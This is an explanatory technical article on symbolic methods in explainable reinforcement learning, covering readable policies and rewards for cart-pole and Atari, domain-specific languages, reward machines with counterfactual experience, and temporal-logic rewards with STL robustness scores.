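# Symbolic methods in explainable reinforcement learning

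## Reinforcement learning and the symbolic forms a reward or policy can take

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game player or a robot controller, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. The result is usually a neural network, whose numbers people can't readily interpret. Explainable reinforcement learning is research that aims to make such agents understandable. Its symbolic methods write either the reward or the agent's behaviour in a form people can read, which may be a formula, a decision tree, a set of logical rules, an automaton or a program.

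### Cart-pole and the basic concepts

A small balancing task called cart-pole is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A pole is attached by a free hinge to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) described the version that Gymnasium, a widely used software library, still includes.

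At every step the agent receives the state of its environment. In cart-pole the state consists of four numbers, or state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The agent then takes an action, which is a push of fixed force to the left or right, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the reward is 1 for every step. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the total reward of an episode, so the maximum return is 500.

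The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. Textbooks describe this setup as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In cart-pole, the transition function is the physics of the cart and the pole, which the agent does not know in advance.

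Learning means changing the policy until the return rises. Many algorithms go by way of an action-value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy from then on. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If the old estimate is 10, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has a value of 12, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the update moves the estimate a tenth of the way from 10 to 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, giving 10.288. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, raising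 the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected. Actor-critic methods, such as the popular proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn a policy and a value function together. Since the state variables of cart-pole are continuous, a table cannot hold an entry for every state, so a neural network replaces it.

Even a small policy network can be too complex for a person to follow. *S-REINFORCE* (2023), which trains a network and a formula side by side, uses a single layer of 128 units for cart-pole, between the four inputs and the two action probabilities. With the usual bias terms, the network has 512 + 128 + 256 + 2 = 898 parameters. Working out one action by hand takes 768 multiplications, and a full episode has 500 actions.

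Even a patient reader would struggle to interpret the network. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of position, speed, angle and angular speed, which rarely corresponds to anything a person would name, and then applies a non-linear function to that sum. With the common choice of function, which outputs zero for every negative sum, 128 units can divide the state space into as many as 11 million regions, each with its own linear rule. A trained network will use far fewer. Its behaviour may even be close to a two-term formula, but nobody can see that by looking at the weights.

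### Readable policies and explanations added afterwards

One approach is to require a policy that a person can read directly. Another is to keep the network and explain it after training. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) uses "interpretability" for the readability of the model itself and "explainability" for outside procedures that help clarify a trained model's decisions. Many other authors use the two words as synonyms. Typical post-training explanations are a sentence in plain language or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered for an action.

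The main argument for readable policies is that people can directly inspect the policy that chooses the agent's actions. An engineer who finds a wrong threshold in a decision tree has found a fault in the controller and can correct it there. An explanation added to a policy is not guaranteed to match how the policy decides. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn against plausible but invalid rationalisations, which increase people's trust in an agent without being grounded in how it decides. They also note that people draw highly subjective conclusions from saliency maps.

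The main argument for explaining a network after training is performance, since the explanation does not change the network and the agent loses no return. The approach also works on existing agents, including those that act on camera images, where there is no short list of named variables to write a rule about. The performance argument is weak for cart-pole, where short policies do well, but much stronger for a robot with dozens of joints.

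A policy in symbolic form can still be hard to read. Glanois and colleagues call a model simulatable if a person can work through its inner steps, and they point out that a very deep decision tree is not simulatable, while a network with a handful of hidden units may be. They also describe decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to make sense on its own. A short formula over obscure engineered inputs is not decomposable. Intelligibility also depends on the reader, since an end user, an engineer and a legislator will want different things.

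### Five symbolic forms

The examples below are illustrations, not tuned controllers. In them, x is the position of the cart, θ is the angle of the pole in radians (positive when it leans right) and ω is its angular speed. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* page gives a sample starting state in which x = 0.012, θ = 0.023 and ω = 0.015. In this state, the pole leans right by a little over one degree and is slowly falling further.

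An equation computes a number from the state variables. One possible policy is to calculate

u = θ + 0.5 ω

and to push right if u is positive and left otherwise. In the sample state u is about 0.03, so the cart moves right, under the leaning pole. A reader also notices at once that x is missing, and can predict the weakness: nothing here stops the cart from drifting off the end of the track. A reward can take the same form. The formula r = 1 − (θ/0.21)² − (x/2.4)² pays 1 for an upright pole at the centre of the track and about 0.75 for a pole at the centre that leans 6 degrees.

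A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in an action:

```
ω > 0.3?
  yes: push right
  no:  ω < -0.3?
         yes: push left
         no:  θ > 0?
                yes: push right
                no:  push left
```

The sample state passes down the two "no" branches and then goes right. An ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, so its boundaries on a plot of θ against ω run parallel to the axes. The equation above gives a slanted line, which such a tree can only approximate with a staircase, and a finer staircase needs a bigger tree. Milani and colleagues list this as a drawback of trees, along with their not being differentiable, which means the standard method for training networks doesn't work on them directly.

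Logical rules attach an action to a combination of predicates, which are statements about the state that are true or false. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) uses an ordered list of rules. The agent checks the rules in order, takes the action of the first one whose predicates all hold, and uses a default action if none does. A cart-pole policy in this format might be "if θ > 0.02 and ω > −0.3, push right; if ω > 0.3, push right; otherwise push left". Rules can also refer to objects and the relations between them. For example, "if the gripper holds a cup and the cup is above the shelf, open the gripper" applies to any cup.

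An automaton is a set of states, or stages of a task, with events that move the agent from one to another. Cart-pole doesn't need an automaton, because its four numbers contain everything that matters for the next push, but a task made up of errands does. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) represents the task "get mail and coffee" as an automaton with four states: the start, only mail, only coffee, and both. If the agent gets the coffee first, the automaton moves to the coffee state and gives a reward of 0. Getting the mail then moves it to the final state, and the designer can attach a reward of 1 to that move. An automaton that gives rewards in this way is called a reward machine. It records which items the agent already has, which can't be determined from the agent's position. The agent needs this record because, in the same corridor,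 it should turn one way if it still needs coffee and the other way if it still needs the mail.

A program can combine all of these, and can store intermediate results:

```
if x > 1.5:        target = -0.05
else if x < -1.5:  target = 0.05
else:              target = 0
if θ + 0.5 ω > target:  push right
else:                   push left
```

This repairs the fault in the equation. When the cart is far to the right, the program's target is a pole that leans slightly left, so the cart has to travel left to stay beneath it. Searching over programs is harder than searching over small trees because there are vastly more of them, and a long program may be no easier to follow than a network. The forms overlap, since every path through a decision tree is a logical rule and the whole tree is a program made only of "if" and "else" statements.

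### Three routes

An agent can use a symbolic reward, a symbolic copy of a network, or a symbolic policy produced directly by search. A person can read the reward in the first case, the copy in the second, and the policy itself in the third.

A symbolic reward lets people read what the agent is rewarded for, but the policy normally remains a neural network. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) discover rewards in the form of small symbolic trees and use them to train a neural policy. A readable reward reveals little about how the policy behaves. In cart-pole, the reward is a constant 1 per step, but this does not make the 898 numbers in the network any easier to interpret. A policy that lets the cart creep almost to the end of the track earns the same total of 500 as one that holds the centre. A readable reward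 does let an engineer check the objective, see that it does not penalise drifting, and add a term that does.

Symbolic transformation starts with a network that has already learned the task, called the teacher. The researcher runs the teacher, records the states it encounters and the actions it takes, and fits a tree, formula or program that predicts the action from the state. This produces a readable copy of the policy but does not make the teacher itself less opaque. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes fitting a tree directly to these state-action pairs as the most common way to get a readable policy from a trained one.

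A symbolic copy of a neural-network policy can either explain the network or replace it. If the network goes on acting, the copy is an explanation added afterwards, and its value depends on its fidelity, which is how often it reproduces the network's actions. In the words of Milani and colleagues, the explanation is then "still the approximated model, not the original policy". If the copy takes over, its return matters instead. A copy with high fidelity can still earn a low return. In the cart-pole task, a copy with 95 percent fidelity differs from the network on about 25 of 500 steps, which may be harmless while the pole is nearly upright but may end the episode when it leans 11 degrees. Milani and colleagues also note that such a copy is based only on the states in its examples and may fail in new ones. A good cart-pole network seldom lets the pole lean far, so it provides few examples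 of how to recover.

Direct symbolic learning has no teacher to imitate. It tries out symbolic policies in the environment and keeps those with a high return, so the finished policy contains no network and can be inspected in full. Shahnazari and colleagues evolve their rule lists this way. A network can still help with the search, though the search process is then not readable. In *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Landajuela and colleagues train a network to propose formulas, and only the resulting formula controls the task.

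Some methods need no separate teacher but still convert the policy after training. Researchers can train a "soft" decision tree, which replaces each yes-or-no test with a gradual one so that the tree can be trained by gradient descent, and then harden it into an ordinary tree. Milani and colleagues note that hardening lowers performance. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* presents SYMPOL, a method that trains an ordinary tree with PPO to avoid that loss. An agent could also have both a symbolic reward and a directly learned symbolic policy, which would make both its objective and its choice of actions readable.

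The main surveys classify methods by other criteria. Glanois and colleagues divide them by component, separating the inputs, the models of transitions and rewards, and the decision-making. Milani and colleagues divide them by what an explanation is about, whether the features behind a single action, the training experience and task structure that shaped the agent, or its long-term behaviour. They file readable policies and symbolic copies under the features behind single actions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what a method explains (a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or one action) and how. He places the methods that produce these same trees and programs under whole policies, because their main product is a readable policy and the explanation of any one action follows from it.

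Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque one. These counts overstate the lead of the first group, because 20 of its 54 works concern hierarchical policies, which split a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 set out to make the policy interpretable. *Explainable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Roth, Manocha and colleagues, 2024) uses a much finer classification, with 12 attributes and 42 categories and subcategories.

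## Choosing the symbols and the language

Before a search for a readable reward or policy can start, someone has to choose the symbols it may refer to and the operators that may combine them. The symbols may be sensor values, predicates such as "the gripper holds the cup", or objects found in an image. For programs, the second choice is the domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language that fixes which programs the search may consider. The search can find only policies that these choices allow.

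### Named sensor values

The easiest tasks already describe their state in a few named numbers. In a version of cart-pole where the force of the push can vary, Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found this policy with their method DiffSES:

push = cart speed + 2 × pole angle + 3 × angular speed

A reader can follow it because each variable has a physical meaning.

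The designer still chooses which numbers to include, and that choice affects how well a policy generalises as well as how easy it is to read. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined experiments in Karel, a grid world where programs sense only the cells next to the agent. Earlier work had trained programs and neural networks on small mazes and tested them on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The programs scored 1.00, the maximum, and a network that saw the whole grid scored 0. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only the neighbouring cells and its own last action, it also scored 1.00. An agent with this narrow view can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A more complex recurrent network had failed with the same view, so the simpler architecture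 helped too. Some of the generalisation credited to programs therefore came from their short list of inputs.

### Predicates and their grounding

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) defines a predicate as a label, the types of object it applies to, and a classifier that returns true or false for a given state. Grounding a predicate means connecting its label to sensor data, which the classifier does.

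*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical rule over hand-defined predicates, for a task with keys and doors:

```
pickup(X) :- key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X, Y).
```

A symbolic policy might include the rule that the agent should pick up X if X is a key, Y is a door and the two have the same colour. In a simulator that stores the colour of every object, checking "same colour" takes a one-line comparison. A robot with a camera would need a classifier that works despite shadows and reflections.

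Even a simple relation like "left of" can need a different definition in each game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) compares three Atari games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, "left of" means left of the midpoint between two flags that the player has yet to reach. Earlier systems needed an expert to write a separate function for each game.

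GRAIL learns these functions instead. For each predicate, a small neural network takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects, scaled by the size of the screen, and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. Reward alone is a poor guide, because nothing stops the networks for "left" and "right" from swapping meanings. A language model therefore writes a generic definition of each predicate in Python, and training penalises disagreement with it:

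loss = policy loss + c × (1 − t/T) × disagreement

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and c sets the strength of the penalty. The disagreement is an average over a 49-by-49 grid of offsets. This schedule reduces the penalty to zero, so the generic definition shapes only the early learning, and the rest depends on the game itself.

In a simplified Kangaroo without enemies, the agent scored 3,683 points with the expert's definitions and 3,625 with GRAIL's. It scored 910 with the language model's unchanged definitions and 1,280 with definitions learned from reward alone. Learned grounding can thus replace expert work in simple settings. In the full game, where a neural policy shares control with the rules, GRAIL had the highest return but reached the goal 0.79 times per episode, against 3.48 for the expert's version. People or language models still have to supply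 the list of predicates and the rules.

A fixed list of symbols is a particular problem in robotics. Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues conclude in *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics* that pre-defined predicates and rules largely confine a robot to well-structured environments and tasks. Recent systems use a large pre-trained model to extend the list. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), such a model proposes candidate predicates, and the system keeps the subset that best helps a planner find plans like those in successful demonstrations. However, *ExoPredicator* simplifies perception, so it does not test whether a robot could recognise the new predicates in camera images.

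### Objects extracted from images

An Atari frame consists only of pixels, so a symbolic policy needs a perception step that turns each frame into a list of objects.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) split the policy of their SCoBots agents into three parts. An object extractor lists each object's class, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous position. A set of fixed functions then computes relations, such as the speed of an object or the distance between two objects along one axis. A decision tree uses these values to choose the action. In Skiing, for instance, the agent steers right when the signed horizontal distance between the player and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. The researchers first train a small network to choose the actions and then convert it into the tree.

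SCoBots matched or beat image-based networks on all nine Atari games in the 2024 experiments, but the researchers had removed concepts they considered unimportant and added extra rewards in some games. The agents also did not have to detect objects in images, because the researchers used OCAtari, a library that reads object positions from the game's memory.

DiffSES starts from pixels. Its detector, SPACE, learns without labels to separate a scene into foreground objects and background. The system keeps the 16 most probable objects and records the position and velocity of each along two axes, which gives 64 input variables. A neural teacher learns to play from the images. A search then fits one formula per action to the teacher's choices and refines it. The detector stays frozen throughout, so it can't learn from the reward which objects matter.

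Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, removed that restriction in their system INSIGHT, which trains perception and policy together:

1. Neural agents that can already play the game generate about 10,000 frames.
2. A segmentation model, FastSAM, outlines the objects in every tenth frame, and a tracking model, DeAot, follows them in between. The outlines give each object's centre, width and height, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
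3. A much faster perception network learns to predict from a frame which objects are present, where they are and how large they are.
4. A neural actor plays the game and learns by PPO. Its input is the perception network's internal features, which can hold more than coordinates.
5. An equation actor sees only the predicted coordinates and learns to reproduce the neural actor's action probabilities. It is a network whose units compute sums, products, squares and cubes. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero, so that what remains is a short formula.

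Steps 4 and 5 run at the same time. The system collects a batch of play and makes several training passes over it. All but the last pass update only the neural actor and the perception network. The last pass minimises

L = L_PPO + L_imitation + 0.001 × L_sparsity + 2 × L_perception

The first term rewards good play, the second makes the equations match the neural actor, the third keeps the equations short, and the fourth keeps the coordinates close to the labels from step 2. All four terms adjust the perception network, which becomes more accurate on the objects that the equations use. In the racing game Enduro, the average error for those objects was 6.7 percent of the screen, compared with 12.2 percent when the researchers froze the perception network.

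The table gives average scores from 2024, after 10 million steps of training. Luo and colleagues trained both networks in it as comparison agents.

| Game | INSIGHT's equations | Network using images | Network using coordinates only | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 9.3 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 | 5,775 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 | 32 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 | 20,182 |
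| MsPacman | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 | 15,693 |

INSIGHT's scores are best read as about equal to the image network's. Its average was higher in seven of nine games, but each game had three training runs, and the results differed widely between runs. INSIGHT scored far higher than the earlier symbolic methods on most games. In Space Invaders, for example, it scored 1,233, compared with 792 for DiffSES.

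Since then, much of the work has moved from detecting objects to using them. GRAIL takes its objects from OCAtari, and *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) also gives its agent, NEXUS, a ready-made object list. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) is an exception. It turns Atari images into symbols and learns probabilistic logic rules from an expert's play, using recordings of where people looked as extra guidance. In robotics, *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) reports that object-based image features help robots learn manipulation, with 48 percent success on real-world tasks for one version. Those features feed a neural policy and have no names that a rule could use.

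### Operators and domain-specific languages

After choosing the symbols, the designer chooses how a policy may combine them. A short list of operators keeps the search manageable. With the four inputs of cart-pole, there are 81,920 ways to write a formula with exactly three operations, each of them +, −, × or ÷. With the 64 inputs of DiffSES, there are about 5.4 billion. Doubling the list to eight binary operators multiplies both numbers by eight.

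A short list of symbols can express more if the symbols are well chosen. Earlier Atari work applied statistical operators such as skewness to whole images, and Zheng and colleagues found the resulting policies hard to interpret. When the inputs are objects, arithmetic can express useful ideas. In Pong, y_ball + c × v_ball × (x_paddle − x_ball) estimates the height at which the ball will reach the paddle, where v_ball is the ball's vertical speed and c converts horizontal distance into time. DiffSES has 12 operators, including comparisons and "not". INSIGHT has no logical operators, so its policies can't directly express "if oxygen is low, surface; otherwise chase the diver", which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation.

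A DSL can also build in knowledge of the task. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a language for the racing simulator TORCS in which every program switches between PID controllers, a standard type in engineering. One of its programs amounts to this:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
else:                                           target = 0.40
output = 3.97 × P + 0.01 × I + 48.79 × D
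```

P is the gap between the target and the engine-speed reading, I is the sum of recent gaps, and D is the latest change in the reading. The search only has to find the conditions, the targets and the multipliers for P, I and D.

Programs in this restricted language drove more slowly than neural networks, taking 2 minutes 38 seconds per lap on the training track Aalborg, compared with 1 minute 49 seconds for the networks. On unfamiliar tracks, the programs finished while the networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that slower driving had kept the programs from crashing, so they trained networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. All four networks that learned to complete Aalborg then finished both of its test tracks. Lap times alone can't show whether the language excluded faster programs or the search failed to find them.

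The choice of action symbols also matters. Emunds and colleagues argue that rules for individual joystick movements quickly become too complex to read. In NEXUS, the rules choose among skills such as "go to the surface", and a neural network carries out each skill. The rules are shorter, but a person can read only why the agent chose a skill, not how the network carries it out.

Some behaviour is impossible to write in a language without memory. Suppose a car has to leave a tight parking space, and its policy takes as input only the gaps to the cars in front and behind. A driver would edge forward until the front gap is small, reverse until the rear gap is small, and repeat. Halfway between the two cars, the readings are the same whichever way the car is moving, yet it should sometimes go forward and sometimes back. An if-else rule over those readings always picks the same action there. If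 the rule is "reverse when the front gap is below 0.3, otherwise go forward", the car backs up slightly, the front gap rises above 0.3, and the car goes forward again before the rear gap is small.

One remedy is a richer language. In the state-machine policy that Rajabpour and colleagues describe, the car stays in a "forward and left" mode until the front gap shrinks to 0.30, and then switches to a "back and right" mode. The other remedy is to add the last action to the symbols:

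```
if front gap <= 0.3:      reverse, steering right
else if rear gap <= 0.3:  go forward, steering left
else:                     repeat the last action
```

An ordinary decision tree can express this. The same approach works in general. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory, but that a memoryless policy is enough if the designer treats the memory as part of the state.

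A search may fail to find a solution even when the language can express it. Only two of 30 training runs for the parking state machine produced a policy that worked from all 100 test positions. Rajabpour and colleagues had a language model propose programs in full Python for a sparse maze. After 21 rounds it arrived at breadth-first search, a textbook path-finding algorithm, though the program assumed that the agent could jump between distant cells. Python is vastly larger than any of these DSLs, so a search can succeed in a large language when it has good suggestions to start from.

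### How a poor choice shows

If the symbols omit something the task depends on, the return levels off and more searching doesn't help. This probably happens to SCoBots in MsPacman, because their objects and distances don't describe the maze. The straight-line distance to a ghost is the same whether or not there is a wall in between. Delfosse and colleagues say that future versions need a concept of mazes.

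Yang and colleagues test directly for missing predicates. Their system looks for two attempts at the same robot skill that should both have succeeded according to its current predicates, although one failed. It then asks GPT-5 for a predicate that separates the two, and keeps the suggestion only if it helps to explain the attempts recorded so far. In a simulated kitchen, a planner solved 40 percent of the hard problems with the resulting predicates, compared with 2 percent when the model was asked for predicates in bulk and 58 percent with predicates defined by an expert. The same idea applies to policies, where two states with identical symbols but different best actions suggest that a predicate is missing.

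A plateau can also come from the language. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations from SCoBots, the decision trees scored lower in six of nine games, while a network with the same inputs did noticeably worse in only one. The positions still contained the necessary information, but an ordinary tree can't subtract one position from another, as a network can. Training a network on the same symbols is therefore a useful check of whether they contain enough information, though not a conclusive one. In BeamRider, the coordinates-only network scored less than half as much as INSIGHT's equations, which also use only coordinates. Coordinates can therefore support a higher score, so the network's low score must come from how it learned or how accurate its coordinates were.

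A perception error gives a sound rule the wrong inputs, so the return recovers when the policy receives the true objects. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) replaced the memory-reading step in SCoBots with a learned detector. In Boxing, the best rule set scored 91.2 with true objects and 51.8 with detected ones, while in Pong the score fell by less than one point. In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the player, so a rule about the distance from player to flag could measure from a tree instead. Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect by hiding objects from a finished DiffSES policy. Its score in a circus game fell from 7,690 to 4,200 when the crucial objects were hidden 30 percent of the time, and did not change when only an unimportant object was hidden.

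The hardest fault to notice is a symbol whose name doesn't match what it measures, because the return may stay high. In some of GRAIL's training runs, "left of ladder" became true near a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" gave higher values on the top platform, probably because reaching it earns such a large reward. Shindo and colleagues found these errors by plotting each predicate's truth value across the screen. Hand-written definitions can have the same fault. In Seaquest, the expert's "close by enemy" gave nearly the same value everywhere. Coordinates can mislead too. In Freeway, INSIGHT scored 32.7 against a human's 29.6, yet the object coordinates in its equations were wrong by an average of 15 percent of the screen. Anyone who reads those variables as exact positions will misunderstand the policy, even though the formula is short.

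## Writing the reward as an automaton, a logical formula or a program

A reward of 1 per step is enough for cart-pole, but a task such as "fetch a coffee, take it to the office and break nothing on the way" is harder to express, because reaching the office should earn a reward only if the agent already has the coffee. An ordinary reward function takes only the current state, the action and the next state, so it has no record of earlier events. Designers can supply that record by writing the reward as an automaton, a temporal logic formula or a program.

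### Reward machines

The automaton is a reward machine, like the one for "get mail and coffee" described earlier. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the full definition. The stages of the task form a finite set of machine states. One is the start state, and some may be final states that end the episode. At every step, a labelling function checks which events are true in the environment, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A transition function δ_u(u, σ) gives the next machine state from the current machine state u and the set σ of true events, and a reward function δ_r(u, σ) gives the reward. In a more general version, each machine state has its own reward function, which can also depend on details such as the force a robot applies.

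The coffee task comes from their office world, a grid with coffee, mail, an office and decorations that break when the agent steps on them. With names added for the stages, the machine looks like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | decoration | failed | 0 |
| has coffee | office | delivered | 1 |
| has coffee | decoration | failed | 0 |

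Any other event leaves the machine state as it is and earns 0. "Delivered" and "failed" are final.

Suppose the agent starts in a corridor and enters the office at step 3. The machine is in "no coffee", which has no row for the office, so it stays in that state and the reward is 0. At step 9 the agent reaches the coffee, and the machine moves to "has coffee", again with a reward of 0. At step 16 the agent enters the office again, the machine moves to "delivered", the reward is 1 and the episode ends. Stepping onto a decoration earlier would have ended the episode with a return of 0.

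The agent entered the office twice, perhaps from the same square and with the same action, and earned 0 the first time and 1 the second. The reward is therefore not Markovian if the state is only the agent's position. A policy based on position alone also fails, as in the mail-and-coffee task. Both problems disappear if the agent learns over pairs of environment state s and machine state u. Q-learning then estimates Q(s, u, a) instead of Q(s, a), and any other standard algorithm can use the pairs in the same way. The table is larger, since a grid of 100 squares with two non-final machine states gives 200 pairs.

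### Counterfactual experience

Learning over pairs can be slow. When the agent walks into the office at step 3, plain Q-learning records only that this step earned nothing without coffee. But the machine is available to the learning algorithm, which can work out what the same step would have earned in every other machine state:

```
real:            corridor, no coffee,  go right  ->  reward 0, office, no coffee
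counterfactual:  corridor, has coffee, go right  ->  reward 1, office, delivered
```

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), a method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, learns from both actual and counterfactual experiences. With their learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for "go right with coffee" rises from 0 to 0.5, although the agent has never found the coffee. When the agent does find it, this estimate already favors going right, toward the office.

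The invented experience is valid because the machine state has no effect on how the agent moves. If a robot moved differently when carrying a full cup, the environment state would have to include whether the cup is full. Tabular Q-learning with CRM is still guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. CRM needs an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy did not choose, such as Q-learning but not PPO.

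Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, plus a policy that chooses among them. It often learns faster at first but can settle on a worse solution. For example, the policy for fetching coffee takes the agent to the nearest coffee, even if going to another one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

In the office world, the researchers ran 60 trials on four tasks. CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally and did far better than plain Q-learning. In a larger, Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks, such as making a bridge from wood and iron, plain Q-learning failed almost completely.

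The clearest results are from Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, earning a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, CRM averaged about nine laps and the hierarchical method about six. CRM learned to brake before the turning point, while the hierarchical method ran at full speed and overshot. DDPG, the underlying algorithm, was no better than random on its own after 30 million steps, or more than three days of computation.

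But the hierarchical method did better than CRM when the robot had to reach a single distant point and earned the reward of 1,000 only there. With the hierarchical method, the robot reached the point in under 90 steps, while CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable. Counterfactual experience helps only if the agent's actions would have earned a reward in another machine state, and in this task they seldom would have.

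Both methods need fewer steps in the environment, but each step takes more computation:

| Average running time | Plain learning | CRM | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office world, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like world, all tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world (touching coloured balls in order), all tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |

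An algorithm can also use the machine to generate small intermediate rewards. The usual method assigns a potential Φ to each machine state and adds γΦ(next) − Φ(current) to every reward. For the coffee task, Toro Icarte and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 and get potentials of −0.9 for "no coffee", −1 for "has coffee" and 0 for the final states. The agent then receives an extra 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it. Breaking a decoration adds 0.9 or 1.0, but this does not change which behaviour is best, because the discounted extras add up to 0.9 in every episode, including one in which the agent wanders forever. The objective is easier to understand from the machine without these extras. The extras sped up Q-learning and CRM in the grid worlds but did not help in the continuous tasks.

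### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order of events in a formula. It combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time, mainly "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". The coffee task becomes

(not broken) until (coffee and ((not broken) until office))

Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications*, turn such formulas into rewards by rewriting them as the agent makes progress. When the agent gets the coffee, the formula shrinks to "(not broken) until office". The agent earns 1 when the formula becomes true, −1 when it becomes false and 0 otherwise. The remaining formula serves the same purpose as the machine state, and the policy receives it as an input. Breaking a decoration now earns −1, whereas in the machine above it earned 0, the same as never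 delivering the coffee.

The events still need definitions. For an inspection robot, "read the meter" could mean getting within two metres or within twenty centimetres. Hatanaka and colleagues make this distance threshold another input to the policy, so the robot can switch between rough and precise inspections without retraining.

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposes reward machines as a common form into which LTL and other formal languages can be translated, so that the learning methods above work for all of them. But the translation can be much longer than the original. For example, "visit ten rooms in any order" takes ten "eventually" clauses, while its machine needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to record which rooms the agent has visited. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) cautions that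 such large automata can obscure the original task. In these cases it is better for people to read the formula and for the learning algorithm to use the automaton.

### Signal temporal logic and its robustness score

Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities and can include time limits, as in "within 10 seconds, get within 0.1 m of the goal". It also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the score is the margin. As *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines it, "f is at least μ" scores f − μ, and "f is at most μ" scores μ − f. The other rules build on these values:

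- "Not A" has the score of A with its sign reversed.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two scores, and "A or B" the larger.
- "Always A" takes the smallest score of A over the time interval, and "eventually A" the largest.
- "A until B" considers each moment at which B could come true. It takes the smaller of B's score at that moment and A's lowest score up to then, and keeps the best result.

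Take a robot that should always stay more than 0.5 m from an obstacle and eventually get within 0.1 m of its goal. A run of three steps could look like this:

| Step | Distance to obstacle | Score (distance − 0.5) | Distance to goal | Score (0.1 − distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The "always" part scores 0.1, the smallest value in its column, and the "eventually" part scores 0.05, the largest in its column. "And" takes the smaller of the two scores, so the whole run scores 0.05, which means the robot satisfied the formula by a margin of 5 cm.

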